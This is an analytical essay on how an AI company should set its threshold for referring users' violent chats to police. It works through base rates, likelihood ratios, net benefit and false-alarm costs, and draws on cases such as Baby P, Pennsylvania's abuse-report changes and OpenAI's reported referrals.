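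Medicine developed this way of thinking because doctors constantly treat people who may not be ill. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein used decision theory in *Primer on Certain Elements of Medical Decision Making* (1975) to choose the cut-off for a test that gives a continuous score. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer added a second threshold in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980). A doctor should do nothing when an illness is very unlikely and treat it at once when it is very likely. In between, the doctor should order a test if the result could change the decision and the test isn't too costly or dangerous. At a company that monitors chats, human review corresponds to the test.

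### A billion users and a hundred attackers

The numbers in this example are invented. A chatbot has one billion users, of whom 100 will attack people. Software flags 90 per cent of those attackers and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Human reviewers then refer 80 per cent of the flagged attackers and 0.1 per cent of the flagged harmless users.

| | Future attackers | Harmless users | Share who are attackers |
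|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | about 1,000,000,000 | 0.00001% |
| Flagged by software | 90 | about 1,000,000 | 0.009% |
| Referred by reviewers | 72 | about 1,000 | 6.7% |

The software wrongly flags only one harmless user in a thousand, but there are so many harmless users that false alarms outnumber correct flags by about 11,000 to one. Human review raises the share of flags that are correct more than 700-fold, but about 14 out of every 15 referrals are still false alarms.

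This system misses 28 attackers while working as its designers intended. The software never flags 10 of them. Reviewers look at the other 18 and decide against a referral, as OpenAI's reviewers did in June 2025. If a referral has a one in five chance of preventing an attack, the 72 correct referrals prevent about 14. About 86 attacks still happen, including about 58 by people whom reviewers had referred to the police.

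Counting mistakes would be a bad way to judge this system. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, pointed out that a psychological test is useful only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. In this example, a company that refers nobody makes 100 mistakes, all misses, while the two-stage system makes 28 misses and about 1,000 false alarms. By that count, the company should close its monitoring team. But counting mistakes this way gives equal weight to a massacre and an unnecessary police visit, and hardly anyone believes they are equally bad.

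In *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) extended the case for explicit thresholds beyond medicine to fields such as public safety and justice. *Better Decisions through Science*, their version for general readers, describes the aim as finding true cases without an unreasonable number of false alarms. Someone therefore has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one true case.

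Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin built that exchange rate into a measure called net benefit in 2006. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the formula as

net benefit = sensitivity × base rate − false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate) × *w*,

where *w* is the odds at the break-even probability. When that probability is 1/201, the odds are 1 to 200, so 200 false alarms cancel out one correct referral. Multiplying by the number of users turns the result into a count of people:

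| Policy | Correct referrals | False alarms | Net benefit, in correct referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refer everyone the software flags | 90 | about 1,000,000 | about −4,900 |
| Refer after human review | 72 | about 1,000 | about 67 |

Reporting every flagged user would catch the most attackers, but it would be far worse than reporting nobody. Human review makes the system worthwhile, as long as reading one flagged account, counting both the expense and the user's loss of privacy, does less than about a seventy-fifth as much harm as a false referral.

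The break-even probability of 0.5 per cent applies to the least worrying user the reviewers refer, whereas the predictive value of 6.7 per cent is an average over everyone they refer. The predictive value can therefore be far above the break-even probability even when the threshold is wrong. Suppose the reviewers could pick out 1,000 of the files they had dismissed, ten of which belonged to attackers. They should refer all 1,000, because a 1 per cent chance is above the break-even probability, even though the predictive value would fall to about 4 per cent.

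### How accurate are real predictions?

The example assumes that both the software and the reviewers are very accurate. Their accuracy can be measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. This is how many times more likely a dangerous person is to be flagged than a harmless one. The ratio is 900 for the software and 800 for the reviewers. Multiplying the initial odds that a user is dangerous by both ratios gives the odds that a referred user is dangerous.

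Tools that predict suicide and violence from records fall far short of these figures. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) examined the tools that American courts use to decide whom to detain before trial, and calculated how one of them, COMPAS, would perform where violence is rarer.

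| Prediction | Base rate | Likelihood ratio | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, in studies that followed patients over time (Spittal and colleagues) | 0.7% | 9.9 | 6% |
| Self-harm treated in hospital, in similar studies (Spittal and colleagues) | 2.1% | 9.4 | 17% |
| Suicide in the general population, projected (Spittal and colleagues) | 0.01% | 10 | 0.1% |
| Violent reoffending in one Florida county, COMPAS (Pollanen) | 17.3% | 4.3 | 47% |
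| Violent re-arrest before trial, projected (Pollanen) | 3% | 4.3 | 12% |

The same tool can be right about half the people it labels dangerous in one population and about one in eight in another where violence is less common. This also explains why reviews of similar tools reached such different figures. In 2012, Seena Fazel and colleagues reported a median predictive value of 41 per cent for tools that predict violence, in samples where nearly a quarter of people went on to offend. In 2019, Bradley Belsher and colleagues reviewed models that predict death by suicide, which is much rarer, and found that most had a predictive value of 1 per cent or less.

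How researchers choose their cases also affects how well an algorithm appears to work. In the studies that Spittal and colleagues pooled, algorithms caught 82 per cent of self-harm cases when researchers started with people known to have harmed themselves and added a comparison group, but only 46 per cent when researchers followed a whole group of patients forward. A test of chat monitoring that starts with the chats of known killers would probably also make the software look more effective than it is.

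If the reviewers in the example had a likelihood ratio of 10, they might refer 80 per cent of the flagged attackers and 8 per cent of the harmless users. That would give 72 correct referrals and about 80,000 false alarms, a predictive value of 0.09 per cent. If the company would accept at most 200 false alarms for each correct referral, it would do better to refer nobody. The reviewers would need a likelihood ratio of about 56 to reach the break-even probability.

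Pollanen argues that this limit applies to human judgement as much as to software. Better evidence is needed, because adjusting a tool's scores to make its stated probabilities accurate leaves people ranked in the same order of risk. In the example, the combined evidence from both stages must be 50,000 times more likely to come from an attacker than from a harmless user before a referral breaks even. A kind of message that half of all attackers write would meet that requirement only if no more than one in 100,000 harmless users wrote it too.

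Chats could provide such evidence. The court tools rely largely on criminal records, which are little help in judging what a person intends to do next week, and very few harmless people name a victim, a weapon and a date in a chat. One of the studies Spittal and colleagues reviewed reached a likelihood ratio of about 850 for suicide among American mental health patients, far above the pooled figure. Its threshold was strict enough that it missed about six in ten suicides, and about six in seven of the people it flagged did not kill themselves within the 90 days it covered.

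Recent tests of language models measure something easier, namely whether a model recognises dangerous text:

- *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 models as judges of conversations with AI companions. The false-alarm rate ranged from 3 per cent for the best model to 90 per cent for the worst, which labelled 417 of 465 safe conversations as harmful. Many models did badly on aggression and on intentions that users only implied.
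- *OrgForge-IT* (2026) used artificial records of employees, some of whom were a threat to their company. Two models had the same F1 score, a common measure that combines sensitivity and predictive value. One raised false alarms about 2.1 per cent of normal behaviour and the other about 81.3 per cent.
- *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) had a model tag messages in which users expressed violent thoughts. People checked 20 of its decisions. They agreed with eight of the ten tags and with all ten decisions not to tag.

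Even a 3 per cent false-alarm rate would flag 30 million harmless people among a billion users, 30 times as many as in the example. The models would probably raise fewer false alarms in ordinary use, because requests for recipes or computer code are easier to recognise as safe than the role-play in a test of AI companions. More seriously, none of these tests followed real users to find out who became violent. A model could recognise every violent thought and still predict violence poorly, because most people who express such thoughts never act on them.

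Missed cases are even harder to measure. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes a check on software used to detect suicide risk in 20,000 mental health conversations. Clinicians read a random sample of 600 without seeing the software's results. If they find no missed case in a sample of that size, they can be 95 per cent confident that missed cases make up less than half a per cent of all conversations. This works for suicidal thoughts, which are fairly common in such conversations. But if one user in ten million is an attacker, reviewers could read many thousands of random accounts without finding one.

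In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, that came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people respectively. If these people are a danger to anyone, it is mostly to themselves. Software that treated despair or confusion as a warning of violence would send far too many of them to human reviewers.

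By comparison, OpenAI made just over 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company did not say how many led to arrests or charges, so outsiders can't calculate the referrals' predictive value. OpenAI makes far more reports about child abuse. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 to the American clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026. An image of child abuse is already evidence of a crime, but judging a violent chat usually involves predicting whether the user will act on it.

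### What a false alarm costs

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the police respond to the referral, which the company doesn't control. An officer might make a phone call, or a tactical unit might break down the door.

A case in Brazil shows how serious the consequences can be and how hard it is to tell whether an alarm was false. For about two months, a 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo wrote to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and himself. Diniz (2026) reports in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* that he asked about toxic substances, said he enjoyed watching people suffer, and claimed to have offered someone 50,000 to kill both him and his son. OpenAI told the FBI, which contacted the Brazilian authorities. The state police received the case on 16 June and arrested the man on 19 June, a day before they believed he meant to act.

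Officers who searched his home found four bottles of unidentified substances and a rope tied in a noose, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of the BBC's reporting. Brenno Andrade, who led the investigation, said everything the company had reported proved true. The man denies he meant to hurt his son, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot and committed no crime.

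He spent 54 days in jail. A court released him on 13 August because the police had taken too long to finish their investigation, and prosecutors had still not charged him. He had to wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son and the boy's mother. Investigators were still trying to establish whether he had approached a hired killer. They had his messages but not ChatGPT's replies, and InternetUA reports that OpenAI declined to explain this. Without the replies, it is hard to judge whether the chatbot had steered the conversation.

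OECD's *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, records that the arrest prevented potential harm. Rijo notes that OpenAI linked to a report of the arrest to support its statement that referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. The public evidence doesn't establish either claim. The man's release doesn't establish that he was harmless either, since the court ruled on the delay and not on his intentions.

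The referral may have been right even if he was harmless. Suppose there was only a 10 per cent chance that he would kill his son, and that a warning with a named victim and a date had an 80 per cent chance of preventing it. The referral was then justified if the boy's death would be more than about 11 times as bad as the false alarm, and most people would surely think it would be, even counting the 54 days in jail. The police and the courts made the separate decision to keep him there for so long without a charge, and that decision needs its own justification.

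Other cases are just as hard to classify. In April 2026 a French police tactical unit arrested a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg after the FBI passed on a warning that he had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. Particle News' *FBI Flag of ChatGPT Threat Leads to RAID Arrest in Strasbourg* reports that police found no weapon and prosecutors dropped the case. The man had a history of psychiatric problems, and doctors then kept him in hospital against his will. It is unclear whether he needed the treatment or lost his liberty because of a question to a chatbot.

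Geekflare's *Florida Teen Arrested After Asking ChatGPT About Killing His Friend* reports that police arrested a 13-year-old boy after his school's monitoring software flagged a question he had asked ChatGPT about killing a friend in class. The boy said it was a joke. But in another Florida case, OpenAI reported a man who had told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month, and he received eight years' probation, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*.

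False alarms also affect some people more than others. In the Florida data that Pollanen analysed, COMPAS wrongly labelled 14.2 per cent of Black defendants as likely to commit violence, compared with 4.9 per cent of white defendants. One reason, he argues, is that police watch some communities more closely, so even harmless people there build up longer records. Chat monitoring could similarly affect people who confide in a chatbot every day, since they write many more sentences that might alarm a reviewer than people who use it for homework do.

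The harm extends to people whom nobody reports. In the example, reviewers read the private conversations of a million harmless users and refer about 1,000 of them. Robert Diab, a Canadian law professor, argues in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that users who fear a police report will stop discussing difficult feelings with chatbots. He doesn't measure this effect, and researchers would also need to know how much good those conversations do. But if fear of the police kept even one in a thousand of OpenAI's 1.2 million suicidal users from a conversation that would have led them to help, about 1,200 people a week would lose that help.

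The formula for a single referral leaves out this harm, because the fear comes from the company's general policy rather than any one decision. A company comparing whole policies should include it. Diab also warns that a legal duty to report would swamp the police with ambiguous cases. They would then have less time for each, which would lower *q* for everyone, including the users who are dangerous.

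A threshold can be much lower when the response to a flag is gentler. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the suicide algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They also cite a simulation in which following up high-risk patients could be cost-effective even with a test that caught only 17 per cent of cases and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of other people. A friendly phone call does little harm to someone who didn't need it. Spittal and colleagues object that such a test would miss most of the patients who needed help, and they would rather assess everyone who comes to hospital after harming themselves. A chatbot company can't interview a billion users, but it can show many of them a helpline number on evidence too weak to justify calling the police.

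### Can a massacre and a false alarm be put on one scale?

Many people will object that nobody can say how many false arrests are as bad as eight deaths. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper that uses net benefit to study radiotherapy for breast cancer, acknowledges that the costs and benefits behind this measure are impossible to measure in most applications.

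But a company can't avoid the comparison by refusing to make it. CREATE (2022), a security research centre at the University of Southern California, notes in a report on watch lists that dangerous and harmless people will overlap on any score, however accurate the algorithm. Wherever the company draws the line, it accepts some misses to avoid some false alarms. *Decision curve analysis revisited* shows that each threshold corresponds to exactly one ratio between the two costs. If a referral has a one in five chance of preventing an attack, the ratios are these:

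| The company refers users whose chance of attacking is at least | It treats a massacre as this many times as bad as a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 45 |
| 1% | 495 |
| 0.1% | about 5,000 |
| 0.01% | about 50,000 |

OpenAI's phrase "imminent and credible" contains no number, but the company's reviewers still apply a threshold. If they referred only users who were more likely than not to kill, they would be treating a massacre as about as bad as five false alarms. Few people would defend that ratio once they saw it. But someone who thought the police had only a 1 in 200 chance of preventing an attack could also set the threshold at 50 per cent while considering a massacre 200 times as bad as a false alarm. Critics who want to infer a company's values from its threshold therefore need to know what it expected the police to do.

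People can agree on a policy without agreeing on an exact ratio. In the example, referring users after human review is better than referring nobody for anyone who thinks a massacre is at least 70 times as bad as a false alarm. It is also better than referring everyone the software flags, unless they think a massacre is more than about 280,000 times as bad. Most people's ratios probably fall between those figures, so they could support the same policy while disagreeing enormously about how much worse a massacre is. The range would be narrower if the reviewers were less accurate.

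The ratio also changes with the action. Pollanen cites a cost-benefit analysis in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson concluded that people should be detained before trial only if the probability of a crime is well above 50 per cent. That is compatible with a threshold of 0.5 per cent for reporting a possible massacre to the police, because jail does far more harm to an innocent person than most police inquiries do, and the crimes that pretrial detention prevents are usually much less serious than a massacre.

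Some people reject the comparison because they believe that everyone has a right not to face the police without strong evidence against them personally, and that no number of lives saved elsewhere can justify violating that right for a harmless user. The table doesn't refute them, because they aren't trying to minimise expected harm. But they have to accept that a company following their principle will sometimes fail to report a user whom the break-even rule would have reported, and that some of those users will kill.

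## What goes wrong when a threshold is reset to catch the one case that was missed?

After a monitoring system misses a case, people naturally look for a threshold that would have caught it. This can reveal real faults, but it is a poor way to choose the new threshold. Anyone who adopts a rule because it would have caught Van Rootselaar has tested it on one attacker and on none of the harmless users it will also flag.

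Many rules pass that test. OpenAI could refer to the police everyone who describes gun violence over several days, everyone who admits to enjoying thoughts of murder, everyone it bans for violent content, or even every ChatGPT user. The number of people referred would differ greatly between these rules, and her case alone gives no reason to prefer one of them.

Her case is also little help in predicting how many other attackers a new rule would catch. A rule written around her messages is certain to catch her, but it could miss the next attacker, who may never mention guns or claim to enjoy anything. Statisticians call this problem overfitting. To find out how well the rule works, OpenAI would have to test it on attackers whose chats it had not used in writing the rule.

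O'Leary offered the Canadian government this kind of test when she wrote that the new protocol would refer the banned account. She also promised to keep strengthening the criteria "based on the Tumbler Ridge tragedy and the Canadian context". She did not say in her letter how many other accounts banned in 2025 the new protocol would refer.

### The band between the old threshold and the new one

Lowering a threshold affects only the band of accounts between the new threshold and the old one. The company already refers accounts above the old threshold, and it still won't refer those below the new one. The change is therefore worthwhile only if the band's yield, the share of its accounts that belong to future attackers, exceeds the break-even probability.

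The table compares two invented bands. As in the earlier example, the break-even probability is 0.5 per cent and a referral has a one in five chance of preventing an attack.

| | Wide band | Narrow band |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 9,000 | 900 |
| Future attackers among them | 9 | 9 |
| Yield | 0.1% | 1% |
| False alarms for each attacker caught | 999 | 99 |
| Attacks prevented, on average | 1.8 | 1.8 |
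| Is it worth lowering the threshold? | No | Yes |

Suppose one of the nine attackers kills eight people and the newspapers print her messages. The tragedy is the same in both columns, which differ only in the number of harmless people who wrote similar things. Studying her messages more closely therefore won't show which column is correct, and deciding between them requires data on the whole band.

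The average yield across a band can be good even when part of the band yields very little. If 300 of the 900 accounts in the narrow band contain eight of the nine attackers, the other 600 contain one, a yield of about 0.17 per cent. The company should then lower its threshold only far enough to include the 300.

A company's overall predictive value can also hide a band that isn't worth referring. In the earlier example, reviewers referred 72 attackers and about 1,000 harmless users. Adding the wide band would make that 81 attackers in about 10,000 referrals, or 0.8 per cent. That is still above the break-even probability, so the company could publish the figure as proof that its new threshold was justified, even though the 9,000 extra referrals had done more harm than good.

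OpenAI has published something close to a band measurement for another kind of monitoring. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company estimated that its new classifier for child sexual abuse images would flag 48 per cent fewer uploaded images than its existing tool and find roughly the same number of abusive ones. If the new tool mostly flags a subset of what the old one did, the old tool was sending reviewers a large band of images with a yield near zero. Reviewers can check images by looking at them, but measuring the yield of a band of violent chats requires finding out what the users did later.

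The records for such a study exist. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP. Diab writes that OpenAI assured Solomon it would review past cases under its new protocols. The band consists of the accounts that meet the new criteria but did not meet the old ones. OpenAI did not report these users at the time, so its referrals can't have stopped any of them. This avoids the usual difficulty of telling a prevented attack from a false alarm.

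If the second look turned up 900 such accounts, a yield of 1 per cent would mean about nine attackers and a yield of 0.1 per cent about one, a large enough difference to tell the two yields apart. But to count the attackers, the police would have to check the names of about 900 people, nearly all of them harmless, and they would still miss anyone who had not acted yet.

### When more reports mean less help

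The band calculation assumes that the police deal with each referral equally well however many they receive. Előd Takáts explained why they might not in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), an economic model of the reports that banks must make about suspected money laundering.

A bank knows more about its customers than the government does, so its reports can help investigators by picking out the most suspicious transactions. In Takáts's model, the government fines a bank that fails to report a launderer. As the fine rises, the bank protects itself by reporting transactions that are less and less suspicious. If it ends up reporting every transaction, investigators learn no more about where to look than if it had reported none. Takáts's remedies include lower fines and a fee for each report to discourage needless ones.

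He argued that American evidence was consistent with the model. That evidence doesn't show that the fines diluted the reports, because the rules, the banks' software and the government's interest in terrorist finance all changed over the same years. The logic still carries over to chatbots, because a company that expects lawsuits over its misses but not over its false alarms is in much the same position as the bank.

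This could reverse the verdict on the narrow band. Before the change, the police receive 72 attackers among about 1,070 referrals and have a 20 per cent chance of stopping each attacker, so they prevent about 14 attacks. Adding the narrow band gives them 81 attackers among about 1,970 referrals. If the extra work lowers their chance of stopping each attacker to 15 per cent, they prevent only about 12 attacks, and more people die even though the company catches nine more attackers. The lower threshold prevents more attacks only if the police keep their success rate above about 17.8 per cent.

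### Care applications after Baby P

A threshold can move quickly after a notorious death, as it did in child protection in England. Peter Connelly, a 17-month-old boy known in the press as Baby P, died in the London borough of Haringey in August 2007, although social care workers had visited him more than 60 times. In November 2008 a court convicted his mother and two men of causing or allowing his death, and the public learned what had happened.

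English councils must apply to a family court to take a child into care. Cafcass, the agency that represents children's interests in those courts, counts the applications. The monthly figures below come from CYP Now's *Care proceeding applications soar after Baby P case* and The Independent's *Sharp rise in care applications after death of Baby P*. The yearly figures come from *Care proceedings and the Baby P effect*, by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, and from a later article in The Independent.

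| Period | Care applications in England | Same month a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | 367 | |
| October 2008 | 496 | |
| November 2008 | 592 | 539 |
| December 2008 | 716 | 422 |
| March 2009 | 739 | about 536 |
| Year to March 2009 | 6,488 | |
| Year to March 2010 | 8,694 | |
| Year to March 2012 | 10,199 | |

The timing is good evidence that publicity caused much of the jump that winter. Irwin Mitchell notes that applications did not rise immediately after the boy died. They surged 15 months later, when the details came out.

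The size of the effect depends heavily on the starting point. Applications doubled between June 2008 and March 2009, but June was unusually low, and the rise from March 2008 was 38 per cent. Masson, in *Caring about care proceedings*, quotes two stories from the Independent published three days apart in November 2008. One warned that a sharp fall in the number of children taken into care was leaving others unprotected, and the other reported a sharp rise caused by the "Baby P effect". Some of the rise may have been a recovery that would have happened anyway.

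Anthony Douglas, the head of Cafcass, offered other explanations when he spoke to Community Care. Reports of children at risk had risen by 40 per cent in some areas, and councils might have been complying better with new court procedures. If neighbours and teachers report more children, a council will make more applications even if its own threshold stays where it was. (The neighbours may of course have been reacting to Baby P too.)

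Researchers could not compare councils that had heard of the case with councils that hadn't, because it was national news. The research foundation NFER surveyed directors of children's services and studied six councils in depth. Cafcass (2012) surveyed guardians, the social workers who represent children in court. Such surveys can show why professionals think they acted, but these professionals also knew the story and the figures, which may have shaped their answers. Full Fact's *Is the case of Baby P still driving a rise in applications* judged the data consistent with a lasting effect, and the data do not support a much stronger conclusion.

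The lasting rise is harder to explain than the first jump. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Care applications up 70% since Baby P but major variations among councils*, applications rose from 5.9 per 10,000 children in 2008–09 to 9.7 a few years later. Cafcass attributed this to changes in thresholds or policy because population growth could not explain it. But other causes are also possible, such as an increase in neglect during the recession.

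Whatever the cause, the legal test for taking a child into care did not change that November, but social workers and managers judged that more cases met it. The wording of OpenAI's referral test has hardly changed either, so finding out how far its threshold has moved means looking at how reviewers apply it.

The tightening may well have helped. Martin Narey, who ran the children's charity Barnardo's, called the rise "an appropriate response to child neglect and abuse" in Family Law's *Care applications continue at record levels*, and Cafcass saw no evidence that councils were taking children into care needlessly. If the low figures of mid-2008 meant that councils were leaving children in danger, the old threshold was too high and the scandal corrected it. But nobody measured what share of the about 2,200 extra applications in the following year concerned children who would otherwise have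 come to serious harm. A judge examines every application, so a needless one would not necessarily separate a child from their family.

The surge also delayed help for children whom the old threshold would have caught. CYP Now's *Baby P effect leads to independent guardian delays* reports that the share of children who got a guardian within two days fell. At the end of August 2009, 986 care cases had no guardian. Cafcass had cut the number to 497 by the following January, so this harm was at least partly temporary.

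### Pennsylvania, Connecticut and the duty to warn

Pennsylvania's figures allow a rough estimate of a band's yield. Jerry Sandusky, a former football coach at Pennsylvania State University, was convicted in 2012 of sexually abusing boys over many years. The state then widened its definition of child abuse, required more people to report it and raised the penalties for failing to do so. Most of the changes took effect at the end of 2014.

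According to the state's annual counts, reports of suspected abuse rose from about 29,300 in 2014 to about 40,600 in 2015, and the number that investigators substantiated rose from about 3,300 to about 4,200. The 11,300 extra reports came with about 900 extra substantiated ones, or about 8 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for all reports in 2014.

So the additional reports found abuse less often than the earlier ones, but they were far from worthless. Anyone who would accept about a dozen investigations that find nothing in order to find one abused child should approve of the change. The estimate is crude, because reports were already rising before the new laws and some of the 900 would not have counted as abuse under the narrower definition used in 2014. The figures also don't show whether the children were safer afterwards.

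Connecticut provides a clearer case for tightening. In 1998 an employee of the state lottery shot and killed four colleagues, and the next year the state allowed police to take guns from people who posed an imminent risk to themselves or others. In a 2017 paper, Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues studied 762 of these removals and estimated that one suicide was prevented for every ten to twenty, a very high yield by the standards of the previous section. The researchers had no matched group of people who had kept their guns, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how many people would have used a gun to attempt suicide. If the estimate is roughly right, a law passed after a workplace mass shooting did much of its good by preventing suicides.

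Lowering a threshold can also change what people are willing to say. Griffin Edwards's *Doing Their Duty* (2014) studies the state laws that followed a California ruling on therapists whose patients threaten to kill someone. States adopted different versions at different times, so Edwards could compare changes in their homicide rates. He found that laws requiring therapists to warn increased homicides by about 5 per cent. He attributes the increase to some violent patients avoiding treatment or hiding their thoughts, and to some therapists avoiding violent patients.

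That is a large effect for such a narrow rule. If the law could have affected the treatment of one killer in ten, killings by that group would have to rise by half to raise all homicides by 5 per cent. American homicide rates also swung widely in the 1980s and 1990s, at different times in different states, for reasons that had nothing to do with therapists. A researcher comparing states can easily mistake part of such a swing for the effect of a law. Edwards's result is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it would be rash to apply the 5 per cent to chatbots, because a person who stops confiding in ChatGPT loses something quite different from psychotherapy.

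### What OpenAI's 200 referrals can show

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals in a quarter. It gave no figure for any earlier quarter and no breakdown by outcome or place, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Rijo adds that the company did not separate threats against particular people from broader plots. OpenAI also published no count of false alarms.

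The figure does show that the new criteria have not flooded the police. Two hundred referrals in a quarter is just over two a day for the whole world. Other companies make referrals too, and a few difficult ones could still strain a small police force, but OpenAI alone is far from creating the situation in Takáts's model.

It also limits how much harm false alarms from referrals can have done. With a break-even probability of 0.5 per cent, one future mass killer among about 200 people would justify referring them all. But most people OpenAI refers are probably not planning a massacre. If the typical danger is a single killing, and one killing is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even probability rises to 4.8 per cent, so about ten of the 200 would have to be dangerous.

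Without a baseline, we can't tell from the figure how much the change in criteria added. If the old criteria would have produced 180 of the 200 referrals, the band is tiny and its yield hardly matters. If they would have produced 20, nearly everything OpenAI now sends to the police comes from the band. A comparison with earlier quarters would help but wouldn't settle the question, because the number of users and the quality of the software also change. Reviewers could measure the effect most cleanly by recording, for each referral, whether it would have met the old criteria.

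Rijo reports that OpenAI cited only two cases as evidence that its referrals were disrupting violent plots: the arrest of the Brazilian farmer and a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. Two cases that OpenAI chose can't show how the other 200 or so turned out.

Some of the publicised cases may fall outside the band. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that the Florida man who threatened to kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month also described waiting for her in the car park of a sports centre and shooting her if she rejected him. He claimed to have bought several guns, though his lawyer later said he owned none. He had supplied a target, a means and a time, so even a strict test would probably have caught him. The Brazilian farmer had named his son and, the police believed, a date. Such cases are good arguments for having referrals, but they are not evidence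 for loosening the criteria.

OpenAI has promised a first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, with updates every six months. According to Rijo, it will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but the company has not committed to any particular metric, not even referral counts by country. A report that consisted of striking examples would have the same weakness as the October announcement. The most useful information would be how many referrals met only the new criteria, what the police found in each, and how many users who were flagged but not referred later hurt someone.

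False alarms will be the hardest to count. OpenAI lets users appeal bans, which gives it some idea of how often its bans are mistaken. But a person who never learns they were referred to the police can't contest the referral, so the company will depend on what the police choose to tell it.

### The case for a looser test

OpenAI may still have been right to loosen its criteria, because there is a good argument for the change that does not depend on the killings.

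O'Leary's letter implies that reviewers used to look for a target, means and timing in the chats. But a user who doesn't supply all three may still be dangerous, because people planning an attack have no particular reason to tell a chatbot the date. Suppose that 30 per cent of attackers and almost no harmless users spell out all three. Without the full set, the odds that a user is dangerous then fall by only 30 per cent. A reviewer who would otherwise put a user's chance of attacking at 1 per cent should lower it to about 0.7 per cent, which is still above the break-even probability of 0.5 per cent. Yet a rule that requires all three details would exclude this user, along with 70 per cent of all attackers.

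Anyone could have made this argument in June 2025, and some of the employees who wanted to call the police may have made it. The 30 per cent figure is invented, and the argument fails if attackers nearly always disclose their plans. Still, it offers a reason to doubt the old test without relying on hindsight.

The old threshold had also been set under public pressure. When OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might report users to the police, people were furious, Al-Sibai reported for the technology site Futurism. One critic invoked Stalin. After the attack, the public was angry that the company had reported too little. If the earlier pressure had kept the threshold too high, the later pressure may have moved it closer to where it should have been.

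A single case can also expose a fault that needs no statistics to confirm. Van Rootselaar's second account showed that a user banned for violent content could return unnoticed. OpenAI can improve its detection of returning users without reporting more people to the police, and it would mostly be closing accounts that its rules already forbid. Lowering a threshold that may be too high, by contrast, means accepting more false alarms.

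OpenAI is also adding responses that do less harm when the user turns out not to be dangerous. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and that the company may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. OpenAI can reasonably take these steps on much weaker evidence than it would need for a referral. It is unknown whether they prevent violence, and some users may move to another chatbot.

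Diab objects to forcing companies to report more mainly because they see only fragments of a person's life. The police knew about Van Rootselaar from their visits, and doctors had hospitalised her against her will more than once. The chats may have been the information the police lacked, since a history of crises is more worrying when combined with a stated wish to commit mass murder. This is at least as plausible as the view that a referral would have told them little they needed to know.

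Some commentators therefore want companies to send worrying chats to an independent body of threat assessors, who would decide what to pass on to the police. Banks in Canada already report suspicious transactions to an agency that works this way. Such a body could make even the wide band useful if it had access to other records. If it passed on 80 per cent of the attackers and 8 per cent of the harmless users among the 9,000 accounts, the police would receive about 726 accounts, including about seven attackers. About 1 per cent of the accounts they received would belong to attackers, ten times the proportion in the whole band.

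Diab accepts that a triage body could reduce over-reporting, but he objects that it would still depend on companies scanning millions of private conversations. In this example, about 8,300 harmless people who were falsely flagged would avoid a police referral, but a public body would have read their chats.

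## What does the law ask, and can judges and juries set the outcome aside?

OpenAI wrote its own referral test, but an American jury may decide whether the test was good enough and whether staff applied it properly in June 2025. Most of the claims against the company are for negligence, which means causing harm through a lack of reasonable care. A plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995, *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*).

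To decide breach, jurors must ask whether the defendant took reasonable care given what it knew, or should have known, before the harm. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* describes this as standing in the defendant's shoes at the time. In principle, jurors must disregard the fact that the precautions failed.

In 1947 Judge Learned Hand reduced reasonable care to one line, in a case about a barge that had broken loose. A defendant who skips a precaution is negligent if

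B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the injury and L is the size of the loss.

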